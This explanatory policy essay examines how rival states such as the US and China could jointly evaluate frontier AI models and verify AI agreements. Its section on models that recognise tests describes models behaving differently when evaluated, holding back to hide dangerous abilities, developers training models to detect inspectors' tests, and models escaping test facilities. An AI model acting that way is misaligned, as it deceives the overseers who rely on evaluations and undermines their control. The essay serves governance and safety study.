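| Protocols (agreed procedures and best practices) | Less challenging | States and companies may bend standards to their own interests |
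| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | More challenging | A rival could tamper with it or use it for harmful work |
| Evaluations | More challenging | Testing techniques can improve a rival's models; some tests contain sensitive knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on their reasoned judgement of the risks. They did not compare the four areas' benefits or advise rivals to avoid the harder two. The risks also vary within each area. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals few national secrets, but testing its hacking ability may reveal many.

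Governments have so far done most of their joint work with allies and on evaluations, one of the harder areas for cooperation. A better precedent for rivals dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

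### What the cheaper options expose

Common standards are the easiest place to start. Rivals could agree on how many attempts a model gets at each task, how to report uncertainty and what counts as an AI incident. Before the September 2026 summit, Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that China and the United States should develop common rules "if possible", as China Daily reported in *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). His colleague Sun Chenghao suggested regular discussions between officials and technical experts, though neither he nor Zhou proposed joint tests.

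Exchanging testing methods is riskier than it may appear. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester needs tricks like this to find out what a model can do, but a developer can use the same tricks to improve a product. General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, is safer to share because it reveals little about any particular danger.

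Parallel tests of open-weight models need no company's consent, and there is a modest precedent for including Chinese testers. Concordia AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute were partners in a regional exercise run from Singapore, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*. Even commercial rivals in the same country find it difficult to agree on testing. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

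Summary results on unreleased models would be more valuable because they could warn a government months before release, but they are also the easiest to falsify. A state might understate a score to avoid alarming its rival or overstate one to look strong, and the rival would have no model to check the score against. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, makes a similar point about companies, saying that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

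### A worked example: two states, one model

Suppose two rival states test the same open-weight model on 100 public hacking tasks. They use the same prompts, tools and limits, and give the model ten attempts at each task. Each state publishes only the number of tasks the model solved at least once.

Suppose also that the model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves 50, and has a 1-in-15 chance per attempt of solving each of the remaining 20. Over ten attempts, it has a roughly even chance of solving each of those 20 (1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so its expected score is about 40. Each state's score would typically vary by about two points by chance (√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2). Two honestly reported scores would differ by seven points or more only about 4 percent of the time.

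After the joint test, each state privately repeats the tasks with its own best tools.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test, published | 40 | 42 |
| Same tasks with the state's own tools, secret | 65 | 48 |

Each state learns from the published scores that the other can run the test competently, but it learns almost nothing about the model that it couldn't have found out alone. Although both states have kept the agreement, A knows that a skilled attacker could get far more out of the model than the scores suggest, while B doesn't and may even find the matching scores reassuring.

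The single score also hides which tasks the model solved, how it solved them and whether it found any unknown software flaws.

An outright lie is riskier. If A published a score of 30, B could repeat the test, get about 40 again and ask to see A's logs. But B might attribute a score of 36 to chance. A could also skip the test and copy B's score. To prevent this, the two states could exchange codes before either reveals its score, each calculated from the state's score and a secret random number. The codes would expose any later change to the scores.

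The exercise gives both states a common scale. If a later model scored 80 under the same conditions, A could warn B and B would know what the number meant. But matching scores don't prove that the test measures real hacking ability. If the developer had trained the model on the public tasks, both states would get the same inflated score.

### Why the most useful tests are the hardest to share

Public hacking tests have become too easy for the best models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that with some additional training and human expertise, the company's agents had surpassed every public test within four weeks. He thinks the tests are still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

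A harder test needs software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build one and said he would have to buy "zero-days", flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). At those prices, a test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. A state that shared it with a rival would give that rival 40 ways to break into other people's computers. Reporting the flaws to the software makers would remove the danger but soon make the test useless.

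Biology has the same problem. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to work out which steps would stop a novice and then ask about those steps, so the questions show an attacker what to learn, even without the answers. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state trying to build a model with a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of that ability to measure its progress.

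Testers also have to keep their questions from the developer. Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a developer who knows the questions can "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes but is still dangerous. In effect, rivals learn least about catastrophic risks from the tests they can share most easily.

### A sealed computer for the model and the test

One way around this is to let a test and a model meet inside a computer that neither side can look into. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Its partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The method relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able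 to read. In outline, it works like this:

1. Both sides approve the code that will run.
2. The developer loads the model into the enclave and the tester loads the questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces cryptographic evidence that it used the approved code.
4. The tester receives the results without seeing the model's parameters, and the developer never sees the questions.

Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its own unreleased prompts, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote PySyft. This test went further than a 2024 trial by AISI and Anthropic, which used only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2. Harack wrote in *AI Verification* (2026) that the AISI trial's approach could already be applied at scale. That seems optimistic, since OpenMined acknowledges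 that the trial protected no real secrets.

The Singapore pilot is a long way from a test between rivals. Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale, and answering a set of prompts is much simpler than running a hacking agent for hours. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. The Chinese government is unlikely to put secret weapons questions on an American company's computers, and Google is even less likely to send an unreleased model to a data centre in China.

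Harack himself doubts that today's enclaves could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would oversee. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an earlier report he wrote with colleagues in 2025, describes a similar plan that combines such a centre with special checking equipment in ordinary data centres. The full system would take a few years of research and engineering.

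A secure facility also wouldn't settle how much the tester may see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe three levels of access:

- **Black-box:** The tester asks questions and reads the answers.
- **Grey-box:** The tester also gets some internal data or can train the model further.
- **White-box:** The tester sees everything, including the parameters and training data.

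Each level allows a more rigorous test than the last but increases the risk of theft or tampering. The study, which Google supported, concerns private testers, so the risks would presumably be greater with a rival government.

Even black-box testing can give away something valuable, because a rival that collected enough of a model's answers could use them to train its own. The facility could reduce this risk by releasing only a final score, but the score would be harder to trust because testers couldn't read the transcripts to find faults in the test.

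### When a model recognises the test

Sealed computers protect secrets, but they can't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) reports that one outside organisation examined a Claude model and did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model was so aware of being evaluated.

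This weakens a partner's results even if the partner is honest. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's model is dangerous, and the available test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance the government should still give to the model being dangerous after its partner reports a clean result. The figures are illustrative.

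| Situation | Chance that the model is dangerous despite a clean result |
|---|---|
| Honest partner; model behaves normally | 17% |
| Partner hides one bad result in five; model behaves normally | 26% |
| Honest partner; a dangerous model recognises half of all tests and holds back | 38% |
| Partner hides one bad result in five; a dangerous model recognises half of all tests and holds back | 40% |

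In this example, a model that holds back during tests does more damage than a partner that sometimes lies, and is harder to correct for. A government that suspects its partner lied about an open-weight model can repeat the test, but this may not expose a model that holds back, because the model may recognise the second test too. Looking inside the model might help, but requires the deeper access that rivals are least willing to give.

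A developer could train a model to recognise an inspector's test. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

Models can also escape from a test, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. If one escaped from a jointly run facility, the two governments would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and each would have reason to blame the other's equipment. Disconnecting the facility from the internet would reduce the danger but make hacking tests less realistic. Before sending a model abroad, a state would want to know how the host contains its tests, but a full answer might reveal weaknesses in the host's security.

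### Verification by treaty

A treaty could require every developer to test its frontier models before release. Governments would then have to check that the developer had tested the same model it released, and that it had no others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways of checking:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
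|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all computing | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Staff may stay loyal to their employer |
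| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies look for hidden work | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. States could probably evade the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also caution that proof of compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer. For example, a state could verify that a model had passed a test even if the test was useless.

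*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often make up for immature technology. Inspections would let governments start sooner, but inspectors would see more than a well-designed sensor would record. China already admits some foreign inspectors to its civil nuclear sector, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works alongside Chinese regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, treats this arrangement as a possible precedent.

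The most ambitious proposal would stop most frontier development instead of testing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. A council led by the United States and China would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

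Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They think the danger of extinction justifies these drawbacks, so a reader who considers that danger remote has little reason to accept the treaty.

### What critics say about inspection

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* objects more generally that every gain in assurance may expose something valuable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, because verifying a ban on those would have required intrusive inspections.

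AI could make this trade-off worse. A series of harmless-looking reports on computing use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI could extract more from the same reports years later. The article therefore calls for systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what inspectors have collected. According to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

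Politics is another obstacle. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", and that smaller agreements on AI and nuclear weapons are more promising.

Others are more hopeful about the technical side. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), suitable preparation could make the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close the gaps quickly if they later want a treaty.

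Joint research would be a sensible first step, and it has begun outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by Chinese and Western researchers on November 24, 2026, examines how the two countries could develop verification methods they both trust. This fits the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues that rivals can study verification together more easily than they can evaluate models together. Joint research would also let Chinese and American specialists look for flaws in the equipment before either government had to rely on it.

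A first agreement might only require states to declare large training runs. War on the Rocks calls this more plausible than a limit on AI's capabilities, because both countries could continue development and neither would be taken by surprise. But the leading country would still have to believe that its lead might not last.
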